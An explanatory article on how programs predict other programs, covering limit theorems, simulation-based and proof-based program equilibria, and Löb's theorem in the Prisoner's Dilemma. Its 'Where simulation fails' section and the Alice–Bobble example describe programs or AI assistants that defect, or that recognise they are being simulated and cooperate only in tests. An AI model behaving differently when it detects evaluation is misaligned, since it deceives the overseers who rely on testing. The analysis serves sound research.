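# How agents predict the outputs of programs they cannot fully simulate

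## Why can an agent not simply run the program it wants to predict?

Decision theory, game theory and mathematical logic all bear on the problem of how an agent should act when the outcome depends on a program it cannot run to the end. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, and it is usually a program itself. If the other program is short, the agent can simulate it by running it step by step and observing the output. Otherwise, it has to predict the output another way. Researchers have proposed several methods, including running simulations that stop at random, searching for a proof of what the other program will do, and assigning probabilities to the results of computations that nobody has carried out.

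A deterministic program, meaning one that draws no random numbers, has at most one output for each input. Any such output is fixed even if nobody has computed it, like a far-off digit of π. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the consequence with a box containing a very complicated machine. A ball enters the box through one chute, and the machine sends it out through one of two others. An observer who does not know which machine is in the box has empirical uncertainty about the exit, which looking inside would reduce. An observer who has the full blueprint may still be unable to tell where the ball will come out if the machine is intricate enough, even though the blueprint determines the answer. This is logical uncertainty, and more computation reduces it.

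Standard probability theory cannot represent an agent that knows a program's code but is uncertain of its output, because the theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) quotes Alan Turing against this view. Turing observed that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that a person who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences, an assumption he called useful but false. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds that an agent could have a complete mathematical description of its universe and still be uncertain of most of what follows from it.

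The program an agent wants to predict is usually an opponent, a predictor, or a successor. An opponent in a game is also trying to predict the agent, and Demski and Garrabrant note that if each does so by running the other, the result is an infinite loop. A predictor forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. A successor is a program that the agent writes, or turns itself into, to carry on its work. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent able to check, by simulation, what its successor would do in every situation would already have all the successor's answers, so the successor would be no smarter than the agent.

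### The contrarian program

Suppose there is a general predictor P, a program that takes the source code of any program and returns that program's output in finite time. For simplicity, assume the only possible outputs are C and D. Another program, the contrarian, fetches its own source code and runs P on it. If P returns C, the contrarian outputs D, and otherwise it outputs C.

Whatever P returns, it is wrong about this program. The argument does not depend on how P works, so it covers a P that searches for proofs as well as one that has learned from a billion examples. More computing power does not help, because the contrarian then runs the more powerful P.

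Plain simulation never returns a wrong output, but on some programs it never returns anything. This is how it avoids the error on the contrarian. To simulate the contrarian, P has to run it. The contrarian then runs P on the contrarian, that copy of P starts another contrarian, and so on without end.

A predictor can sometimes protect its forecast by keeping it secret. Demski and Garrabrant consider someone who resolves to do the opposite of whatever a predictor tells them, and conclude that the predictor must be either inaccurate or silent. They compare this to mapping the final route of an unfinished road when the construction crew will see the map and build the road so as to disprove it. The mapmaker could hide the map from the crew, but P cannot hide its forecast from a program that contains P's code, because that program can compute the forecast itself.

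Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 shows that a program can obtain its own source code, as the contrarian's first instruction requires, without storing a copy of itself that contains another copy, and so on forever. *The Recursion Theorem* (Keller, 2010) puts the result informally as "a program can have access to its own description". Such a program can be written as a header followed by a body. The header is a line that defines s as the text of the body. The body's instructions take s and assemble a longer text consisting of the line that defines s, followed by s itself. This text is the header plus the body, which is the whole program. The body can then use the text in any way, such as passing it to P.

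Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, use the theorem to build a contrarian that does arithmetic. Suppose an adding program could take any two programs that list the decimal digits of a number and list the digits of the sum. The first program lists 0.222…, and the second starts listing 0.777… while running the adder on the pair. If the adder's output begins 0.999…, the second program switches to 8s, and a carry lifts the true sum above 1. If the output begins 1.000…, the second program switches to 0s, and the sum stays below 1. The adder is wrong in both cases, so no such adder exists.

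### What the limit theorems rule out

Three theorems use the contrarian to prove general limits. The best known is that no program can correctly determine, in finite time and for every program and input, whether that program ever stops on that input. Strachey (1965), who had heard a proof from Turing, gives a short one. If a halting test T existed, one could write a routine that runs T on the routine itself. The routine would loop forever if T returned "it stops" and stop if T returned "it does not", so T would be wrong in either case.

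Hamkins and Nenu find no halting problem in Turing's 1936 paper, although textbooks usually credit it with proving the problem undecidable. Turing's machines run forever by design, but he did prove an equivalent question undecidable, namely whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the familiar self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that Turing deserves qualified credit.

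Because of the theorem, an agent that wants to simulate a stranger's program has no general way to check beforehand that the run will end. If the program has produced no output after a billion steps, it may be slow or it may be stuck, and no general test can tell which.

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, extends the limit from halting to program behaviour in general. If a property concerns what a program does rather than how its text reads, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide in every case whether a given program has it. It is easy to check whether the source contains an if-statement. But whether the program outputs "cooperate" on a certain input is a question about behaviour, so no test can correctly tell for every opponent whether it will cooperate. A one-sided test is still possible. It confirms cooperation only when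 cooperation is certain and otherwise returns "don't know", so it turns away some programs that would have cooperated.

If a program must stop within a million steps, its output is decidable, because an agent can run it for a million steps. But no general method can predict every time-limited program in much less time than the program itself takes. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. It states that a machine can solve strictly more problems when given sufficiently more time. *Time Hierarchies* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2007) gives the example of problems that can be solved in n⁵ steps, where n is the length of the input, but not by any method that takes on the order of n² steps. In the proof, a machine with the larger time allowance simulates the machines with the smaller one and negates their answers.

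An agent can therefore predict a program that has less computing time than it does, but has difficulty predicting one that has as much. Even a hypothetical device that solves the halting problem would not remove this difficulty. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016), then a research group at Oxford, explained that a machine with such a device can predict any ordinary program, but a second machine with the same device could look up the prediction about itself and do the opposite. One way around this problem is to use reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer at random where a fixed answer would be contradictory.

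These worst-case results show that every predictor fails on some program, but they do not show that any particular program is unpredictable. Anyone other than P can easily predict the contrarian by running P on it and reversing the answer. DefectBot, a program that ignores its input and always defects, is even easier to predict. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) remark that a proof of its defection will not fit into ten characters. In any reasonable proof language, it should fit into a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, and they think a hardworking undergraduate could probably write it by hand. Which programs between DefectBot and the contrarian an agent can predict depends on the agent's method and on how the other program works.

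### Two games

Most of the work on predicting opponents uses the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), with the row player's listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
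|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets −1. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. If the other cooperates, defecting gets 3 instead of 2, and if the other defects, it gets 0 instead of −1. Two players who follow this reasoning get 0 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

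The reasoning treats the other player's action as independent of one's own, which looks doubtful when the players are programs. Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic agent that plays against a perfect copy of itself. Neither can physically influence the other, but both must do the same thing, so the only possible outcomes are 2 each and 0 each. An agent that holds the copy's action constant while comparing its own options will defect and get 0. If the programs differ but each can read the other's source code, their actions are less tightly linked, and it is not obvious what each should conclude from the other's code.

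Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969, is a similar example involving a predictor. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. Because the money is in place before the agent chooses, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. But if the predictor is right 99 times in 100, agents who take one box average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right. The agent cannot find out what the opaque box holds by simulating the predictor, at least if the predictor works by simulating the agent, because each simulation would have to contain the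 other.

### Proofs about programs

A proof can show what a program does without running it, and sometimes covers infinitely many inputs, as a proof that DefectBot always defects does. The usual system for such proofs is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. PA's statements are only about numbers, so logicians assign a number to every program and every computation, which turns "this program outputs C on that input" into a statement about numbers. The method works for any programming language, as Critch and colleagues stress, so two agents can reason about each other even if they are written in different ones. A completed simulation also counts as a proof, since the record of the run shows the output.

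The same coding lets PA express statements about its own proofs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes "PA proves φ" from □φ, read "φ is provable". The first is a claim we make from outside the system that a proof ending in φ exists. The second is a formula of arithmetic expressing that some number encodes such a proof, and PA can use it as a step in further arguments. With a subscript, □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k symbols, where k is the proof budget of the searching program. PA does not prove "if □φ, then φ" for every φ, and Löb's theorem specifies exactly when it does.

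A proof is worth acting on when the proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If a sound system proves that the opponent cooperates, the opponent cooperates. An agent learns much less from failing to find a proof. Duclaux and colleagues caution that a failed search for a proof of cooperation does not in general provide a proof that the opponent defects, nor a proof within the same budget that the search had to fail.

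One of their examples, AntiBot, is the contrarian in this new setting. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, cooperating if it finds one and defecting if not. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate and the proved sentence would be false, but a sound proof system cannot prove a false sentence. So the search fails and AntiBot defects, which means that "AntiBot defects" is true but has no proof of at most k symbols. It does have a longer proof, which checks each of the finitely many candidates in the search. This argument closely resembles older results. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) observes that the halting proof runs a program on its own source code, and that a very similar program, run on its own representation, yields Gödel's first incompleteness theorem.

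A search through proofs of limited length always ends, but it can take a very long time. According to Aaronson, a brute-force search through proofs of 1,000 binary symbols would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates to check, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before it finished. Whether a much faster method exists is essentially the P versus NP problem, which remains open. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove theorems about what the searches in the programs they study would find, rather than running those searches.

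## Can two programs predict each other by simulation?

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action for its player. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could gain by submitting a different one. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits the idea to J. V. Howard, who published it in 1988, and says Moshe Tennenholtz formalised it further in 2004. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) also cites a 1984 paper by R. Preston McAfee.

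McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all found the same way to make cooperation stable in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Their program, which later authors call CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. With the payoffs given earlier, two copies cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 0, so neither player has a reason to switch.

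CliqueBot only compares the two programs' texts and makes no prediction, so it depends on details that make no difference to behaviour. If one player adds a comment to the code, the texts differ, both programs defect and each player gets 0. In *49* (Filan, 2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld gives the example of two people who word the same rule differently. One writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect", the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate", and their programs defect against each other. Players who rely on CliqueBot therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

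Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare each other's text can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Some program equilibrium produces any set of payoffs that the players can reach by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least their minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, because the other player can always defect. An equilibrium could therefore have one player always cooperate while the other cooperates 60% of the time, for average payoffs of 0.8 and 2.4. Game theorists call results like Tennenholtz's folk theorems. Researchers who study simulation ask how much of his result still holds when programs respond to an opponent's behaviour instead of its text.

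### Stopping at random

The obvious way to respond to an opponent's behaviour is to run its program with one's own source code as input, then copy the action it returns. This works against DefectBot, but two programs that both did this would simulate each other forever and never return an action.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the regress by adding a random step:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate at once, without looking at the opponent.
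2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this program and output whatever action it returns.

Oesterheld calls this the ε-grounded FairBot. It does not search for proofs, unlike the original FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates.

Suppose both players submit the ε-grounded program. Each run cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise starts another run. The chance that the chain is still going after n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last run returns "cooperate", and each earlier run copies the answer of the run it started. Both players therefore cooperate every time, however small ε is. If the program immediately defected with probability ε instead of cooperating, the same copying would make both players defect.

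Let N be the expected number of runs in the chain, including the player's own program. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain with the same expected length. So N = 1 + (1 − ε)N, which gives N = 1/ε.

Whether the two programs form an equilibrium depends on what a player could gain by defecting. Suppose an opponent defects against the ε-grounded program with probability q. The ε-grounded program defects only if it runs a simulation and the simulated opponent defects, which has probability (1 − ε)q. In the payoff table, a player gets 3 if the other cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating, whatever the other does. The opponent's expected payoff is therefore

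3[1 − (1 − ε)q] − (1 − q) = 2 − q(2 − 3ε).

Any defection lowers this payoff if ε is below 2/3, leaves it unchanged if ε is exactly 2/3, and raises it if ε is higher. Cooperation between two ε-grounded programs is thus an equilibrium exactly when ε is at most 2/3. Oesterheld gives the same bound for a slightly different payoff table, and adds that the two players can use different values of ε. One value can be zero, since a positive value for the other player is enough to end the chain of simulations.

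With ε = 0.05, the chain averages 20 runs, and about one chain in 170 goes past 100. On average, a player who always defects gets 0.15 instead of 2, and the ε-grounded program loses 0.05 against that player. Raising ε to 0.5 cuts the average chain to two runs, but it also raises the defector's payoff to 1.5 and the program's loss to 0.5.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Cooperating at once corresponds to the first round, and running a simulation corresponds to looking back one round. The same method can turn other repeated-game strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move into programs for a one-shot game.

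Like tit for tat, the ε-grounded program cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone. The ε-grounded program gets 2, but would have got 3 by defecting. Filan objects that people submit naive programs, and that a good program should exploit them. Oesterheld replies that CooperateBot may be a trap. Its author could have chosen at random between CooperateBot and a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. A third program could test for cooperation with the second, and so on. So whether to exploit CooperateBot depends on how likely it is that a strategist wrote it.

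The random step also ends the chain of runs when the opponent is a contrarian, here a program that runs its opponent and does the opposite. If the ε-grounded program cooperates with probability p, the contrarian cooperates with probability 1 − p, so p = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p), or p = 1/(2 − ε). For ε = 0.05 this is about 0.51. The contrarian's simulated action has the same odds as its real one, but the two match only about half the time. This is consistent with the limit theorems, because the ε-grounded program samples from the contrarian's possible actions and does not predict which one the contrarian will take.

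### Three or more players

With three players, a program might simulate both opponents and punish either for defecting. If each run does this with probability 1 − ε, it starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, which is more than one when ε is below 1/2. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that the chance of ever finishing is then at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 5% for ε = 0.05.

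Simulating one randomly chosen opponent limits the number of simulations. This is enough in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a program can punish a defection by defecting against everyone. It fails in a game where player 1 punishes one opponent by taking money from them and giving it to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it cannot tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

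Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first number below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts without running any simulations. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including itself, on copies of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Each simulation has a smaller count than the program that started it, so the process must end. The results correspond to the rounds of a repeated game, so a program can respond to the whole history instead of a single move.

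With this shared randomness, the programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proves a similar folk theorem for games in which the players simulate their interaction together and the simulated players may do the same. It also shows that such a game is strategically equivalent to a repeated game.

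The shared list requires more coordination than Oesterheld's original program. The match with a repeated game is exact only if everyone uses the same list and the same ε, although the programs still halt if the values of ε differ. The programs must also punish any player who uses private random numbers. For small ε, the programs halt with probability 1, but their expected running time is infinite unless they store and reuse simulation results.

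The folk theorem fails without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects and the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers can enforce an equal split, leaving everyone with 9 after fees, but one lawyer cannot stop a defector.

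Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using a private random number. The other two programs simulate it with their own random numbers, so each observes a defection at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other. If each hires a lawyer after observing a defection, both do so at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages at least 10.75, more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. It also gets more than 10 if the others respond by defecting. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs cannot sustain full cooperation here if they use each other's code only by running it and don't threaten to run forever.

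They do recover a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above is one of these games.

In some two-player games, it helps if only one program simulates the other. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then keep all $6, or return $4 and keep $2. Player 1 submits a program that simulates player 2 and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 returns $4. If the program runs one simulation, player 2 can gain by randomly keeping all $6 a quarter of the time, which earns $2.25 on average instead of $2. If it runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, any chance of keeping all $6 lowers player 2's average. It is therefore an equilibrium for player 1 to submit the program with two simulations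 and player 2 to submit one that always returns $4.

### Paying to simulate an opponent

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn exactly what the other will do. Since only one side simulates, there is no regress. In the main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble invest her savings of $100,000. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her savings and Bobble takes $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect and keeps her money in the bank.

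If Alice can simulate the assistant, Bobble, in a sandbox for $7,000, there is a better equilibrium. Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. Alice averages $16,250 whether she simulates or trusts blindly. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and averages the same by defecting, because a defection succeeds only one time in six. Neither can do better by changing strategy.

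Cheaper simulation makes Bobble defect less often in this equilibrium. If the test cost $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1% of the time. Alice would still simulate 5/6 of the time, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation can benefit both players if it takes little enough effort. In other games, simulation can harm both. In one of their examples, two people could profit from founding a company together, but one of them would then protect the proceeds with a password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password and steal the money, the first refuses to join, and neither earns anything.

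### Where simulation fails

Long chains of simulation take a lot of computation, and at ε = 0.05, more than a third of the chains between two ε-grounded programs exceed the average of 20 runs. Every run in these chains just copies the same answer. Oesterheld suggests to Filan that a compiler could recognise this pattern and skip the intermediate runs, but that works only for opponents the compiler can recognise. Setting a time limit avoids long runs but can prevent cooperation. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. It can time out against the ε-grounded program and defect, even though it would have copied a cooperative answer if the simulation had finished.

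An opponent may also run forever, and no general test can detect this in advance. Against such an opponent, the ε-grounded program answers only if it cooperates immediately, which it does with probability ε. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and restrict their results to programs that halt against each other.

Simulation can also mislead if the opponent can tell that it is being tested. The ε-grounded program gives a simulated opponent the same source code that the opponent receives in the real game, so the opponent can't use its input to tell the two apart. Testing an opponent against a stand-in such as CooperateBot is less reliable. The forum post describes a program that cooperates with opponents that ignore their input, as CooperateBot does, and tries to exploit all others. Even with the right input, a program that could read how many simulations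 deep it was running could cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game. Kovařík and colleagues warn that simulations may become harder to disguise as situations grow more complicated and AI agents more capable.

Finally, the player needs a working copy of the program that will play. Kovařík and colleagues point out that an opponent could supply fake source code, change the code after sharing it, or refuse to share it to protect trade secrets. A player who has the right program can run it without understanding how it works. Cooper and colleagues consider this an advantage over proof-based methods, since it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

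## Can a program prove that another program will cooperate?

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that predict their opponents by proof instead of simulation. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. If such a proof exists, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

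The outcome is easy to work out when the opponent ignores its input. CooperateBot's code is a single instruction to cooperate, so PA proves that it cooperates, and FairBot cooperates too. DefectBot never cooperates, so a sound system cannot prove that it does, and FairBot defects.

It is harder to predict what two FairBots will do against each other. The first cooperates only if PA proves that the second will, and the second cooperates only if PA proves that the first will, so each proof seems to depend on the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with the code. Barasz and colleagues point out that an earlier method by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge looks for actions that fit both programs' rules, and often finds several solutions or none. But PA either contains a given proof or doesn't, and Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that the proof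 FairBot needs does exist. His argument depends on Löb's theorem, published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability. Such a sentence could apparently be true and provable, or false and unprovable. Martin Löb showed that it is provable, and his method gives a more general result. With □φ for "φ is provable in PA", Löb's theorem is:

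**If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.**

Anyone who thinks Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound will accept "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, PA itself proves this only for the sentences it already proves.

The proof uses three facts about provability in PA:

- **(a)** If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Checking a given proof is a finite computation, and PA can reproduce any finite computation.
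- **(b)** PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). If an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion.
- **(c)** PA proves □φ → □□φ. This is fact (a), carried out inside PA.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma provides. This lemma is the arithmetic counterpart of the recursion theorem, which gives a program access to its own code. It gives a sentence L for which PA proves that L is equivalent to □L → φ. L means "if this sentence is provable, then φ".

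Now suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Then it also proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ). This is half of the equivalence that defines L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ). By (a), line 1 is provable, and (b) then carries provability from its premise to its conclusion.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ). This applies (b) again, to the right-hand side of line 2.
4. □L → □□L. This is (c).
5. □L → □φ. This follows from lines 3 and 4.
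6. □L → φ. This combines line 5 with the assumption □φ → φ.
7. L. Line 6 is equivalent to L, by the other half of the definition.
8. □L. PA has just proved L, so (a) applies.
9. φ. This follows from lines 6 and 8.

Levine notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved this statement, it would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency.

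### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". From the two programs' code, PA can prove □B → A and □A → B, because each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. Barasz and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
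2. If A and B are both provable, both programs cooperate, so "A and B" is true.
3. PA can carry out both of these steps, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate without either having to wait for the other to finish. The nine lines above, with "both FairBots cooperate" in place of φ, outline a proof each program will eventually find.

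Mutual defection is ruled out because FairBot has no rule that makes it defect when it finds a proof that its opponent defects. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. Löb's theorem would need an implication from provable defection to defection, which this rule does not provide.

Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots cooperate even when their source code or programming languages differ. They can also use different proof systems, as long as the systems share a part strong enough for the argument to work.

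Barasz and colleagues connect this to Anatol Rapoport's argument from the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this kind of reasoning superrationality. It relies on the players being similar enough to reach the same decision, a step that many decision theorists reject. FairBot relies instead on a proof about the opponent's code.

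No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates. It cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent does, and PA is sound.

FairBot is guaranteed not to be exploited only if its proof system is sound, but FairBots can cooperate with each other even without soundness. Barasz and colleagues show that a FairBot using PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with a FairBot using PA plus the true axiom "PA is consistent". However, the first FairBot can be exploited by a program that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. This program always defects, but the FairBot cooperates with it because the false axiom implies that the program will cooperate.

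Like the ε-grounded program, FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which is its main weakness according to the original paper. The paper's PrudentBot avoids this weakness, but it needs proofs that another program's search will fail.

### Limiting the search

No one could run FairBot as a program, because if there is no proof that the opponent cooperates, the search never ends and FairBot never reaches the instruction to defect. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their agents as formulas of arithmetic. An agent cooperates if its formula is true, whether or not any computation would show this. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, a post on the researcher Andrew Critch's website, objects that these agents are "not actually algorithms".

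The obvious remedy is to limit the length of the proofs, but then Löb's theorem no longer applies directly. The post considers a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. One can show from its code that it would cooperate if there were a proof of cooperation within that limit. Löb's theorem requires showing the same for a proof of any length, but this FairBot would never find a longer proof.

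Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for limited searches, later published in a journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). Later work calls the limited program DupocBot(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

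The theorem concerns a statement φ[k] that mentions the budget, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with a copy of itself". Duclaux and colleagues state it in this form:

**Suppose the proof system proves, for all k above some number, that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k]. Then there is a threshold above which every φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.**

DupocBot meets this condition because it cooperates if it finds a proof of φ[k] within its budget. Above the threshold, such a proof exists, so both copies find it and cooperate. Critch also covers programs with unequal budgets, which cooperate if both budgets are large enough.

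Two copies of DupocBot with a sufficient budget also form a program equilibrium. A player could get more than 2 only by defecting while the other player cooperates, and DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

### Why the budget must be large

A proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves. If k is smaller than the number of symbols in "the opponent cooperates with DupocBot(k)", the search must fail, and DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot.

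Cooperation between two DupocBots needs more room than this. The proof of the bounded theorem follows the same nine lines, but each □ now has a length attached. The self-referring sentence becomes L[k], "if this sentence has a proof of at most ℓ symbols, then φ[k]", where ℓ is much smaller than k. Two proofs then have to fit:

- The proof of L[k] has to fit into ℓ symbols. Most of it is the same for every k, but it has to write out the number k, which takes about log k symbols.
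- Given a proof of L[k] that short, there has to be a proof of φ[k] within k symbols. It includes the proof of L[k] and a formal verification that this proof has at most ℓ symbols.

Because log k grows much more slowly than k, some ℓ between them leaves enough room once k is large.

How large depends on the length of the verification. Critch assumed that a system can verify a proof of ℓ symbols with a second proof whose length is proportional to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a weaker bound for their system: the length of the second proof grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ. This is still enough, because ℓ only has to grow like a power of log k.

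In a rough calculation that leaves out all constants, the argument requires k to be larger than (log₂ k)¹⁶. Apart from very small values of k, this holds only when k exceeds about 3 × 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, since the sixteenth power is only an upper bound.

Nobody knows the actual threshold. Levine leaves mathematicians the open problem of how long the shortest proof of φ can be, given a proof of □φ → φ with k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants for a standard proof system would let a programmer choose a budget that guarantees cooperation. Levine suggests starting with two specific programs and a weak proof system, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

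In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's bounded theorem while auditing a list of open problems for Levine. The model proposed a repair, and Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Levine does not describe the gap in detail, but the open problem refers to the "internal domination" that the theorem requires. This probably means that the budget must outgrow what the argument requires and that the proof system itself must be able to prove this.

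The result about DupocBot still holds after the correction. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved the theorem for a budget of k symbols in a fully specified system and, with it, that two DupocBots cooperate.

### DupocBot against its mirror image

CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", has the opposite default to DupocBot. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates. Because the proof system is sound, CupodBot defects only against opponents that defect against it, so it never exploits an opponent. Soundness also ensures that no opponent can exploit DupocBot.

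Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when the two meet with the same budget. The outcome depends on which searches succeed. The table lists DupocBot's action first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| | CupodBot finds a proof | CupodBot finds no proof |
|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot finds a proof** | C, D | C, C |
| **DupocBot finds no proof** | D, D | D, C |

Soundness rules out the top left cell, where DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect. The other three cells are consistent with soundness.

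Duclaux and colleagues eliminate two more by swapping the names of the actions. Their proof system consists of PA, two extra symbols, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Exchanging the two symbols on every line of any proof in this system produces another valid proof with the same number of symbols. This works because the rules of logic treat both symbols alike and PA's own axioms do not contain them. The added axiom comes in both orders, so the exchange turns one version into the other.

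DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot". Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, including in the programs' code, turns each program into the other, so the sentence becomes "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". CupodBot searches for a proof of that sentence. If either sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, so does the other, so the two searches succeed or fail together.

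That leaves only the bottom right cell, where DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof within the budget. This holds for every k, so raising both budgets equally does not change the outcome.

A sentence of arithmetic normally refers to a program by a code number, and exchanging the symbols for cooperation and defection leaves that number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program a name that contains the action symbols, so that the exchange turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. Their result applies to this system, which they designed to treat the actions symmetrically. In a system that wrote cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, a proof and its counterpart with the actions exchanged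 could differ in length, so the argument would not apply directly.

Two DupocBots cooperate when k is large enough, so by the same exchange two CupodBots with the same budget defect. Each gets 0, even though CupodBot looks like the friendlier program because it cooperates by default.

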